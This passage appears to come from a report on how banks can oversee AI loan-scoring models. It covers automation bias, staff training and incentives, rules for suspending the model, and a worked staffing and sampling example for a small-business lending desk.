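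Coney also suggests asking reviewers how confident they are before and after they check the AI's work, to find those who are confident but inaccurate. This could be useful for measurement, but a bank shouldn't use confidence to decide which files need a second look. In Green and Chen's experiment, people's confidence was not a reliable sign of how well they performed, and in two of the loan groups the more confident participants did worse.

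Experience partly protects reviewers from automation bias. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, inexperienced readers called scans normal 63% of the time without AI, but only 23% when the AI wrongly marked an aneurysm. Very experienced readers stayed at 63%. The mammogram experiment is less encouraging about senior staff, and both studies were small. Still, senior officers' time is probably best spent settling colleagues' disagreements with the AI. In *Beyond AI advice*, weak performers gained 17 points over ordinary AI advice when a strong performer settled such disagreements, but lost about one point when another weak performer did.

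Banks should train staff on real cases in which the model failed and on cases where it looked wrong but was right. Giving staff the outcome of one loan at a time can make their forecasts worse. In Green and Chen's experiment, participants who learned after each loan whether the borrower had defaulted began to make extreme forecasts, often of 0% risk, and became less accurate. Banks would do better to show officers the results for groups of loans, for example that 41 of 50 borrowers with scores near 80% repaid.

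Explaining the tool's benefits may help staff who avoid it altogether. FM magazine's *Mitigating algorithm aversion for internal investment decisions* describes an experiment in which participants could pay for an algorithm's advice. About 20% paid when choosing whom to hire, compared with about 50% when choosing a machine. Explaining the algorithm's benefits nearly closed the gap, while a technical explanation helped less. But people who request advice may not use it well, and most loan officers get the recommendation whether they want it or not.

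These rules will achieve little if the bank pays staff for speed. The Zhejiang lender's officers made worse changes when they were behind on approvals. Bonuses for agreeing with the model would reward officers for accepting its output without reading it, and bonuses for overrides would reward them for inventing doubts. The bank can avoid both problems by paying for the quality of a sample of decisions, although someone then has to judge that quality.

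### Decide in advance when to stop

A model can fail on a busy day, when staff are reluctant to switch it off. The bank should decide in advance who can suspend it and write down the conditions, such as a sudden shift in average scores, too many mistakes in rechecked files, or a group of applicants whose repayments no longer match their scores. *AI and Human Oversight* (Kandikatla and Radeljić, 2025) proposes matching human control to the level of risk. In its loan example, the officer has the final say and can pause the model. A large bank may find it more practical to let any officer stop using the model on her own file and raise an alarm, and to have a manager decide whether to suspend it everywhere.

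The policy also has to specify who can turn the model back on, and after what test. Any temporary change should have an end date. When Citigroup's staff raised a control limit during the pandemic, the change had none.

### A desk with 2,000 applications a month

Suppose a bank's small-business desk receives 2,000 applications a month and breaks even on loans with an 83% chance of repayment. The AI decides 1,000 of the applications, all for loans of up to 25,000 euros, with complete files and scores far from 83%. Applicants it refuses can ask for a person to decide. Officers review another 800 that are for larger loans or have scores closer to 83%, and they record a first judgment before seeing the AI's. Officers decide the last 200 without the AI, because these come from new or unusual businesses on which it has little data.

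Of the 800 reviewed applications, 200 are for more than 100,000 euros. If the officer's first judgment on one of these differs from the AI recommendation, a second officer decides without seeing the judgment or the recommendation. The desk expects the two to differ in 30% of these cases, or 60 a month. On the other 600 applications, the first officer makes the final decision but must give evidence to override the AI. If the evidence is inadequate, the file goes to a second officer.

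| Task | Files a month | Hours per file | Total hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Review with an AI recommendation | 800 | 1.5 | 1,200 |
| Decision by staff alone | 200 | 3 | 600 |
| Second officer decides | 70 | 1.5 | 105 |
| Team leader reads reasons for overrides | 60 | 0.25 | 15 |
| Recheck of automated decisions | 50 | 1.5 | 75 |
| Blind second review of acceptances | 40 | 1.5 | 60 |
| Seeded files, including preparation | 25 | 2 | 50 |
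| Appeals against automated refusals | 20 | 2 | 40 |
| **Total** | | | **2,145** |

If each officer has 120 productive hours a month, the desk needs 18 officers. The rechecks, blind reviews and seeded files take 185 hours, about 9% of the total. Seeding 25 files a month gives the desk 50 results every two months. Some of those files should be correct recommendations that look odd, so collecting results on 50 errors takes longer.

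During a trial period in which these checks found no serious problem, officers wanted to override 10% of the 600 monthly recommendations, or 60. If only chance were at work, the monthly figure would usually fall between 46 and 74, so a number outside that range triggers an inquiry. For one officer with 100 such files a quarter, the limits are 4 and 16. About one of the 18 officers would still fall outside these limits by chance every six months, so the inquiry should begin with a reading of that officer's files, without assuming that she did anything wrong. The limits are not targets, and the desk should reset them when it changes the model.

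A bakery's application for 50,000 euros arrives with a letter about its unpaid tax debt. The officer doesn't open the letter and records "approve". The AI also recommends approval, so no second officer looks at the file and no one writes down a reason. The desk accepts 680 recommendations a month and does blind reviews of 40 of them, so the chance that anyone rereads this file before the bakery misses a payment is only about 6%.

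The sample is much better at finding a habit. If officers skip an important attachment in 30 accepted files a month, the sample has an 84% chance of including at least one of those files. The second reviewer finds the letter, and the desk searches its records for other files with unopened attachments. It then adds tax letters to the seeded files and sends every application with such a letter to review, with the letter at the top of the screen. A rule that officers must open each attachment would be simple to add but wouldn't ensure that they read it.

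The next application is from a financially sound café that wants to borrow 40,000 euros. The officer remembers a café that defaulted in the spring and records "reject". The AI gives the applicant a 92% chance of repaying and recommends approval. The officer stands by her decision and gives the reason as "cafés are too risky". Because that reason contains no fact about this applicant, the team leader sends the file to a second officer, who approves the loan.

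If she had written "owner has never managed staff", and this had been true, the refusal would probably have stood. The café would have borrowed elsewhere, and the bank would never have learned that it repaid. Her override rate might have stayed below 16 in 100. The desk could still notice that she refuses cafés far more often than her colleagues do, or it could grant a random few of the loans that officers want to refuse and see whether they are repaid.

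The desk also rechecks 50 automated decisions a month for clear mistakes, such as wrong data or a misread document. If 3% of automated decisions contain such a mistake, a monthly sample would include five or more by chance about once in five years. So if the desk finds five or more, it suspends automation and sends the applications that would have been decided automatically to officers until it finds the cause. If a data fault affects the scores, it suspends the whole model.

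Without the model, the desk would need 6,000 hours to decide 2,000 applications at three hours each. It has 2,160 hours, enough for 720 applications. The bank therefore needs a simpler fallback, such as an older scorecard with a few fixed rules and an hour's review of each file. That would take 2,000 hours, which the desk could just about manage if it postponed its other checks. The bank should rehearse the fallback on a normal working day. Officers already decide 200 cases a month alone, which would help them keep their skill at deciding cases without the model.
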